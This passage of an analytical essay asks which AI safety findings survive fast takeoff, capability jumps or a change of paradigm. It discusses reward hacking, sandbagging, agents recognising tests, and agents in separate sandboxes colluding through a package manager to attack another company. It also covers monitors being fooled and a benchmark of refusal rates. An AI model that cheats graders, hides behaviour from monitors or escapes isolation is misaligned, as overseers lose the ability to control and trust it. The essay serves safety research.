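At 150 points a year, people would have to rely largely on what they had learned before the acceleration. Knowledge of what causes a behaviour should transfer best. For example, if developers reward agents for passing a check, the agents still have a reason to cheat when progress speeds up. But AI researchers might redesign the training, and people would then need to know whether the new method still created that incentive.

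A measured rate would probably be out of date before anyone published it. Fixes would also be less reliable, because each has to work on the next system and six-month rounds would leave no time to check that it does. Christiano thinks fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few model generations. Anthropic recently finished training three unreleased models within about four months, so at that pace the help might not last long. Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and says the hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion.

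Lessons about containment would last longest where a barrier works without constant human review. Companies would have a strong reason to drop a rule that a person must approve every risky action, because at ten times the present rate of progress, a one-week delay would lose as much progress as a ten-week delay does now.

Alternatively, automated safety research might shorten the rounds to a month, allowing three in the 3.6 months available. Claude Sonnet 5 has already improved a stronger model in about 60 hours, but that model was only two ECI points ahead, and at this takeoff speed each monthly round would have to cover a gap of 12.5 points.

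Some parts of a round may be impossible to automate. Let h be the time that people need for reading results and waiting for evidence, a the time needed for work that AI can speed up, and s the speed-up. The length of a round is then

T = h + a/s

Suppose that a six-month round consists of one month of human work and five months of work that AI can do ten times as fast. The round would then take 1.5 months, so only two rounds would fit in the time available. Even an infinitely fast AI researcher could not make the round shorter than a month. If AI also took over the human work, including the review, and did everything ten times as fast, six rounds would fit, as in the slow takeoff, but no person would have checked the results.

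Some of those results would be easier to trust than others. If an automated researcher found that a model deceives its users, people could rerun the demonstration and read the transcript. If it reported that a fix worked, they would also have to trust that it had searched thoroughly for remaining failures. A misaligned researcher could search badly on purpose, and an honest one might share the blind spots of the model it was studying, especially if both came from the same developer. Even the automated researchers in Chen and colleagues' study occasionally cheated.

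People could test an automated researcher by planting faults in models and counting how many it finds. This would show how well it detects faults that people know how to create, but they would have to extrapolate to unfamiliar ones. Some failures also appear only after an agent has worked for days or weeks. Running thousands of copies would uncover rare failures sooner, but it would not shorten a task that takes a month. A one-month round of testing could therefore produce trustworthy warnings, but finding no failures in that time would not justify much reassurance.

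### A jump within the current paradigm

A jump can leave researchers plenty of time overall and still deprive them of the rounds they need most. Suppose one release adds 20 of the 45 points at once and the remaining 25 take 20 months at the slow rate. Researchers could still complete three six-month rounds, but none would involve a model from the range the jump skipped. If agents first deceive people clumsily in that range, nobody would observe clumsy deception.

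Claude Mythos Preview showed how hard it is to recognise a jump. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* extrapolated from Anthropic's results to estimate the model's time horizon at 87 hours, meaning it would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person that long. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Todd considered two explanations for the model's high scores besides chance and a large increase in compute. AI might have begun to learn general skills for acting as an agent, in which case progress on agent tasks would continue to accelerate. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that a feedback loop had started, though Todd doubted this.

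Whether safety findings transfer depends on what caused the jump. If more compute caused it, findings about what gets rewarded in training should still apply. If general agent skills caused it, findings from short tasks would be less reliable, because an agent could combine familiar abilities in longer plans. If a feedback loop caused it, the apparent jump would be the start of a fast takeoff.

Later data favour a lasting acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with otherwise steady progress, but he thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. The feedback that Todd doubted in the spring may therefore have become important by the autumn, although METR's finding that AI had made a large contribution by October does not show that AI was responsible for Mythos.

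If capabilities really do jump, lessons about causes and broad tendencies should transfer better than fixes. The stronger agent would have been trained similarly and would probably have similar habits, but a monitor that caught its predecessor might miss it. Rates close to zero are particularly risky to rely on. For example, GPT-5.5's clean record in AISI's simulation did not carry over to its successors. The general advice to isolate agents would still be sound, but a particular sandbox might be strong enough only for the model its designers expected.

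It may be unclear whether a large advance is a jump or a new paradigm. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says he has long argued that present models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, although he expects superintelligence by 2030. If a developer supplied these abilities by improving how a model uses its notes, most findings about its training would still apply. A new algorithm that continually changed the model's goals as well as its knowledge would be closer to a new paradigm.

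### A change of paradigm

Steven Byrnes describes an extreme version of this scenario in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He expects language models to fall short of superintelligence, which he thinks will come from a different kind of AI that learns more like the human brain. He believes a fairly simple learning algorithm underlies human intelligence. He guesses that once an AI of this new kind does anything impressive, people might need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to make it superintelligent.

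Thirty people working at that pace would finish within a year, leaving time for at most two six-month rounds. Today's agents could help them finish sooner. Researchers would also begin those rounds with little experience of the new system, whereas by 2026 they had studied language models for years.

Byrnes thinks the new systems would be harder to align as well. In his account, language models behave fairly well, largely because pre-training teaches them to imitate people. A brain-like system would instead learn what to do from rewards and its own planning. He expects it to pursue its goals ruthlessly unless someone first works out how to give it better motives. If he is right, the good behavior of present models is especially poor evidence about their replacements, which would lack the training in imitation that mainly produces it.

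People could learn almost nothing about such a system from how often language models show a behaviour. Some causes of the behaviour could still apply, since any learner rewarded for passing a check has a reason to exploit it. Many fixes would not carry over. For example, inoculation prompting needs a model that understands instructions during training, and chain-of-thought monitoring needs a model that reasons in words. Isolation from the internet and tight limits on access would still make sense. But Byrnes imagines that a small group with modest computing power could build the system, so safety procedures designed for a few giant companies might never reach the people who needed them.

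Nobody has built the kind of AI that Byrnes describes, and his timing depends heavily on his view of the brain. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute, which counts against a sudden breakthrough by a small team. Christiano also gives a reason to doubt one, since he expects the remaining changes to be smaller than those of the past decade. But a paradigm change could be much slower. If the new systems spent years as weak research prototypes, researchers could study them from the start, but would still have to replace much of what they had learned from language models.

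Fast progress might make a change of paradigm more likely. If AIs doing research fit ten years of work into one, they will have time to try many more ideas than people could, including ideas for replacing the current paradigm. A capability index could miss such a change, so anyone relying on future systems being the same kind as today's would also need to look at how each new system learns.

### Slowing down on purpose

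People could also change the speed of takeoff deliberately. In the illustration, slowing progress from 150 points a year to 30 raises the number of complete six-month rounds from zero to three. During a complete halt, researchers could investigate existing models and develop fixes, but they could not complete a round until someone trained a successor on which to check those fixes.

Christiano wants developers to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets. He worries that waiting will make slowing down much harder. If a company stops because its newest model is dangerous, and someone steals that model, the company will have to race the thief or let the thief get ahead. He also doubts that current risk assessment methods would reveal in time that development had started to go wrong. His case for slowing early therefore holds even if today's models are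 not yet dangerous enough to justify a pause.

Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has proposed tracking the perplexity of its base models, a measure of how poorly they predict text, to help pace frontier AI development. Perplexity could show whether pre-training was advancing at an agreed rate, but it would miss much of what reinforcement learning adds afterwards and would not reveal a change in an agent's goals. Developers could therefore replace the way their models learn to act while keeping perplexity on schedule.

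Extra time does not make future agents the same kind of system as today's. If the next agents acquire their goals through a different process, more years of work on present agents will mostly teach researchers about a system that developers are about to abandon. Those years would still help if researchers used them to develop more general tests or to study early versions of the new system.

Researchers can learn most from a slowdown when the new kind of AI already exists but is still weak. They can then find its failures, try to fix them and check the fixes on slightly stronger versions while mistakes remain reversible. An earlier slowdown that restricted only computing power might even hasten the arrival of the new kind of AI by pushing developers to look for more efficient algorithms. The pause on algorithmic progress that Christiano proposes would avoid this effect if developers kept to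 it, but once it ended they could still build a system unlike any they had studied.

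## Which findings hold at any takeoff speed

In a fast takeoff, or after a jump, people may have to act on what they already know about AI agents, with no time to check it on the next system. Some findings are safer to rely on than others in that position. Four questions help to identify them beforehand:

1. Does the finding depend on the agent being weaker than its overseers?
2. Does it depend on the agent not recognising the test?
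3. Does it depend on the present training method?
4. Does it depend on a measured rate, or only on the fact that something can happen?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, the finding will probably stop holding at some level of capability, which AI would reach sooner in a faster takeoff. If the answer to the third is yes, the finding depends on one way of building AI, which could remain in use through a takeoff of any speed. The fourth question separates findings that researchers have to measure again on each system from findings that a single case can establish.

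METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident found that AI agents in separate sandboxes can organise an attack on another company. This would have been just as true of agents far more capable than the investigators, although the attack might then have gone undetected. The agents attacked even though they knew they were in an evaluation, so that knowledge doesn't undermine the finding. Their training probably contributed, but the finding doesn't depend on how often such attacks happen.

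Conclusions about the agents' motives are less reliable. METR used AI models similar to the attackers to help analyse the records. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said this analysis was often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning and was "very credulous". If an overseer of about equal ability already tends to believe a misbehaving agent's account of itself, findings about motives will become harder to trust as agents improve.

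### When one case is enough

An existence proof, a case that shows something can happen, remains valid however much AI improves. One example is the attack that OpenAI called the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

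Existence proofs also hold when an investigation is limited. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI restricted METR's inquiry to the week of the attack, although the wider incident lasted two months. More access might have changed METR's account of the causes or shown how often agents misbehaved, but it could not have changed the fact that the agents attacked.

An existence proof is of little use for predicting what will happen next, and people who already expected the event learn little from it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, writes that the incident matched earlier predictions on more levels than he had thought possible. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who write AI as Normal Technology and expect AI to affect society much as earlier general-purpose technologies did, learned more from the incident. In a September 2026 essay,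 they admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

A single case is stronger evidence when it contradicts a general claim about safety. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* describes how agents in separate sandboxes worked together even though nobody had given them a way to communicate. OpenAI let the agents use Artifactory, a package manager that should only have downloaded and installed software. The agents found that they could write files to it, which other agents then discovered and answered. Before July, a developer might have argued that such agents could not work together because they had no intended way to communicate. Future safety arguments cannot rely on that reasoning.

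A developer can still narrow the claim to say that properly isolated agents cannot work together. That may be true, but someone then has to show that the agents are properly isolated in each case. Many safety arguments claim only that a failure is unlikely, and one counterexample hardly affects those. Counterexamples therefore carry over well at any takeoff speed, but their practical value depends on whether developers were relying on the general claim.

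### What a reward pays for

Findings about a training signal still hold when the agent improves, because they describe the scoring rule rather than the agent. The Qwen Team's tests, for example, would give a superhuman agent the same reward for a copied solution as for an honest repair.

Whether cheating pays on a particular task is another matter. Let h be the chance that honest work passes the tests and c the chance that a cheat passes them. Let d be the chance that the developers detect the cheat, and F the penalty if they do, measured against a reward of 1. On average, cheating earns more than honest work when

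c − d × F > h

As an agent improves, its chance of passing honestly (h) rises on most tasks, so the agent has less to gain from cheating. But on an impossible task, h is zero however capable the agent is. Suppose a cheat passes half the time, developers detect it one time in ten, and the penalty equals the reward. Cheating then earns 0.4 of the reward on average, while honesty earns nothing. Some of the tasks OpenAI's agents faced in July were impossible. Developers also have reason to keep training a model on tasks at the edge of its ability, because it learns little from tasks it always passes.

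The main objection is that agents need not learn to want what the training rewards. An agent whose honest attempts usually passed might simply have learned to repair software. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) draw a corresponding distinction between two sources of consistent error. An agent's average behaviour can differ from the training objective, and that objective can differ from what its developers intended. They worry that the second source would dominate as more capable models pursue the training objective more exactly. They did not measure this because they believe their own tasks had no meaningful flaw of that kind. If they are right, knowing which behaviour earns reward will become more useful as agents improve.

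### The case that the lessons are organisational

Kapoor and Narayanan think the recent incidents are primarily a security problem. The AI safety community mostly saw an alignment crisis, while security specialists saw companies that had neglected basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan accept parts of both views, but argue that existing norms of organisational governance would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. They want standards for how AI companies govern themselves to become a main way of pacing AI development.

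According to Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026), OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity, including in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board. ITPro adds that the agents used Artifactory so heavily that they caused an outage. The security investigation that followed led OpenAI to lock the software down, but the company still did not understand the scale of the activity. OpenAI has since said that the early signs "could have triggered an earlier response."

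David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until he left in the autumn, makes the broader complaint that the company fixes problems only after they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He wants AI developers to learn from nuclear engineers and aviation specialists, who use redundancy and planning so that no single error ends in tragedy. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) similarly applies a safety analysis method that treats people and technology as one control structure and traces accidents to a loss of control within it.

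Organisational lessons do well on three of the four questions. A company can investigate strange behaviour and restrict access without knowing how often agents misbehave, whether they recognise tests or how their training works. The first question is harder, because a superhuman agent might not leave a record that people could read. OpenAI's agents left tens of thousands of messages where people could later read them, so a more disciplined company could have acted on them.

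Safeguards that do not rely on detection are more robust. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. The agent might deliberately underperform on tests, making any measurement of its ability unreliable. The company therefore chooses safeguards that do not require one. It inspects the code the agent produces and puts physical safeguards around the robots. Inspection works only if someone can recognise harmful code. The physical safeguards do not depend on this, although an agent with wider access might persuade someone to remove them.

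Speed matters here too, because companies need time to apply even a sound lesson. About six weeks passed between the warning sign in late May and the attack in July. At 15 ECI points a year, capability rises by less than two points in that time. At 150 points a year it rises by about 17, so a company that took as long to respond would be acting on a warning sign from a system much weaker than its current one.

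Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic when it isn't. Weak organisation, the prosaic explanation, accounts for how far the agents got but not for why they tried. Better organisation may be enough for present agents, but above the critical threshold a company would also need to know what its agents would do if its barriers failed.

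Kapoor and Narayanan's advice about organisation may be sound, but their own record suggests that they could misjudge how soon companies will need it. In April 2025, they argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that people could remain in control of AI without drastic policy changes or technical breakthroughs. They now say that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. They also underestimated how fast AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity, because they had not allowed enough for how uneven its abilities are.

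### Speed and paradigm are separate

A finding that would survive the fastest takeoff can still fail when developers change how they build AI. Barrett and colleagues describe four situations that decision-makers can face, according to what evidence they can get:

- The system exists, and people can test it thoroughly.
- The system exists, but people cannot test every situation it might meet.
- The system does not exist yet but is of a known kind, like the next generation of an existing product.
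- The system is unprecedented in kind, with no predecessors and no mature theory.

Present agents belong in the second group, systems of a known kind, for which people can reason from predecessors and established theory. For an unprecedented system, people have only analogies, the history of comparable changes and structural arguments. Barrett and colleagues call these weak and contested but not absent, and they count the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe as an unprecedented system.

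Whether takeoff takes a few months or decades, it could produce a superhuman agent of a known kind or an unprecedented one. Christiano expects the remaining changes to be small, so he would presumably consider the first superhuman agents closer to a known kind than Byrnes would.

A model's written reasoning can leave out considerations that affect its behaviour. This finding remains relevant however quickly such models improve, but it does not apply to a system that does not reason in words. The advice to test every new system before widening its access suits any kind of AI, but a fast takeoff would leave little time to follow it. It would also leave little time for gradual deployment, which Barrett and colleagues recommend as a way to gain direct evidence about an unfamiliar system.

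### Why warnings carry further than reassurances

A warning finding needs only one genuine failure, while a reassuring finding has to cover runs that nobody has seen. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for the gap. If an agent completes n independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as about

3 / n

After 3,000 clean runs, an agent's failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million real tasks. That limit applies only to the same agent under the same conditions. A stronger agent, or one with more access, needs a new test.

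The first two questions give further reason to doubt clean results more than failures. An agent that recognises a test usually has more to gain by hiding bad behaviour than by displaying it. The exception is an agent that misbehaves because it thinks nothing around it is real, as Claude Mythos 5 claimed to believe. Overseers who are weaker than the agent are also more likely to miss a failure than to invent one.

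Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents support what they call their continuity hypothesis, because rogue agents attracted wide publicity while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. This seems a fair description of 2026, but as a forecast it fails the first question because it depends on agents being bad at concealment. The attack is a warning about what agents can do, but its discovery is reassuring only about these agents, which people could still catch.

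Some reassuring findings, like warnings, hold at any takeoff speed. An agent running on a computer with no network connection cannot upload files to the internet, however clever it is. This claim is about the computer, so it doesn't depend on the agent's motives or honesty. It holds only while the computer stays disconnected, and it doesn't apply to a company that wants its agents online.

### Whether failures disappear with skill

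Sceptics of such warnings can reply that weak agents fail because they are incompetent. An agent that loses track of a long task may delete the wrong file, but a better one would not. If most misbehaviour has this cause, warnings from 2026 will go out of date as agents improve.

Hägele and colleagues offer a way to examine this reply, based on repeating the same task many times. They split an AI's error into two parts:

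error = bias² + variance

Bias is consistent error in one direction, and variance is inconsistency between attempts. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has an average squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, all of it from variance. The researchers call the share from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

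The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because harder tasks take longer, but the pattern remained when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task, even though both groups were about equally accurate.

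The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Making these models larger reduced bias faster than variance, as if they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

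Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may sometimes cause industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This would help the sceptic in one way, because many present failures would not be evidence of a hidden aim. But those failures would not necessarily vanish. The researchers doubt that scale alone will remove inconsistency. Averaging several answers reduces variance, but an agent acting in the world often cannot undo its first attempt.

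Critics dispute the conclusion. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, argues that the paper's definition of incoherence is uninteresting and easily confused with the word's everyday meaning. He adds that the results could not justify conclusions about future alignment even if they had pointed the other way. A reader of RobertM's post asks how agents could be getting less coherent while the industry competes on how long they can keep working on a task. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that an explanation unrelated to the models tested would also fit the experiments. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the basic observation but says the measure combines at least three kinds of failure, which need different remedies.

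A simple calculation supports the complaint about the definition. Suppose an agent cheats with probability p, and score a run as 1 if it cheats and 0 if it does not. The ideal score is 0, so

bias² = p², variance = p(1 − p), error-incoherence = 1 − p

An agent that cheated in one run in a hundred, always deliberately and for the same reason, would have an error-incoherence of 99%. In Anthropic's recreated exercise, Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved in roughly 80% of runs and newer models in roughly 30%. Error-incoherence therefore rose from about 20% to about 70%, and would have done so even if every failure had the same cause. This calculation doesn't account for the finding about long tasks, since attempts of similar accuracy still differed in consistency. But it shows that high error-incoherence doesn't rule out a motive.

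Researchers can test the sceptic's reply more directly by tracking one failure across model generations. If incompetence causes the failure, it should become rarer as agents gain skill. But unrequested supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulation became more common from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. The Hugging Face attack also needed hundreds of agents to cooperate over several days, which is hard to explain as random error. Failures that require skill become easier as agents improve, so warnings about them deserve more weight than warnings about clumsy accidents, which may well become outdated.

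### Whether safety disappears with skill

The same doubt applies to good behaviour, since an agent may do no harm only because it does not know how. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined this by testing eight models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on OASIS, a set of 435 tasks in a simulated environment with 53 tools. In 375 of the tasks the user wanted something harmful, and the researchers varied how long the task was and how well the request hid its purpose. The other 60 tasks were harmless.

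Hiding a job's purpose reliably made agents less likely to refuse it. Longer jobs had no consistent effect, and some agents, such as DeepSeek-V3.1, refused the longest jobs more often than the shortest. Ma and colleagues call this the "Complexity Paradox" and argue that the agents could not plan the harder jobs, and that their failures looked like refusals. If so, a more skilled successor with the same values would do more harm.

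The researchers' own data partly contradict the idea that poor planning had been keeping agents safe. In one version of the test, agents had to choose their tools, and in the other, the researchers supplied the right tool for each step. If the idea were correct, this help should have led to fewer refusals, but all eight models refused more often. GPT-5's refusal rate rose from 78% to 91%, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking's rose from 27% to 70%.

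Ma and colleagues suggest that the effort of planning had made the agents less cautious. Seeing the right tool may also have made the harm more obvious. GPT-5-Mini's refusals of harmless tasks rose from 10% to 35%, so some of the increase in refusals was indiscriminate. The paradox may therefore hold for some agents on the hardest tasks, but it does not describe the results as a whole.

When the researchers asked the models beforehand whether a harmful task could cause harm, the models put the probability above 99%. Many went ahead anyway, so failure to recognize the harm was not the main problem. On average, Qwen3-235B-Thinking carried out 69% of the harmful steps, compared with 14% for GPT-5, which often began a task and then stopped. Capability alone did not determine whether an agent was safe. The paper rates Qwen3-235B-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-Thinking as the two most capable models,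 yet the first refused 74% of harmful tasks and the second 27%.

OASIS studies agents that help harmful users, so it gives only indirect evidence about agents with harmful aims of their own, but its method is useful for both. Before relying on a weak agent's good behaviour, researchers can give it the plan or tool that a stronger agent would find for itself and see whether it still declines. This gives a partial preview of the next generation without waiting for it, which would be especially valuable in a fast takeoff. The method cannot test what an agent would do with abilities that researchers cannot supply, such as superhuman skill at concealment.

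### Six findings in four scenarios

The table applies the test to six findings. "Yes" means that the finding should transfer to a superhuman agent in that scenario.

| Finding | Slow and even | Fast and even | Jump within the paradigm | Change of paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in separate sandboxes can organise an attack (METR) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| A test of the final result pays as much for a copied solution as for a repair (Qwen Team) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
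| Learning to reward hack leads to wider misalignment (Anthropic, *Shallow Beliefs*) | Yes, with retesting | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| A judge and monitor cut hacking from 28.57% to 0.56% (Qwen Team) | Yes, with rebuilding | Doubtful | No | Doubtful |
| GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised targets in one test (OpenAI) | Doubtful | No | No | No |
| Companies should isolate agents and follow up early signs of trouble (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes, if they already do so | Yes, if they already do so | Doubtful |

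A new paradigm would not change the fact that the attack happened, but the attack may be a poorer guide to action. The attack involved many copies of language models that could read one another's messages and continue one another's work. A brain-like AI might act alone or have no interest in cooperating. It would still be sensible to assume that such systems could find a hidden channel until tests showed otherwise.

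The finding about rewards would apply to any new system that developers train by rewarding it for passing tests. The only reason it might not carry over is that developers might train the system another way, and they would then need to check the new training signal for its own flaws.

The link between learning to hack and wider misalignment is fairly well established for models like today's. In a fast takeoff, AI researchers might change the training methods that the link depends on. After a jump in capability, a model might also be better at treating a hack as acceptable in one setting without behaving differently elsewhere.

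The Qwen Team's monitor could keep working through a fast takeoff if automated researchers rebuilt it for each new model and people could trust their work, but neither condition is certain. The answer for a jump is "no" because the old monitor would be left checking a much stronger agent before anyone could rebuild it. The answer for a change of paradigm is less clear, because the monitor follows an agent's actions and a new kind of coding agent would still have to act. While such agents were weak, the monitor might detect some of their shortcuts.

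Even in a slow takeoff, it is doubtful that Astra's clean result would carry over to later models. OpenAI could repeat the test on every model, but developers can train models to pass it, and later models may recognise it. A series of clean results on varied, unfamiliar tests would be better evidence, though each new model would still need to be tested.

The organisational lesson suits any kind of AI, but the small group that Byrnes imagines building a brain-like one may never have learned it.
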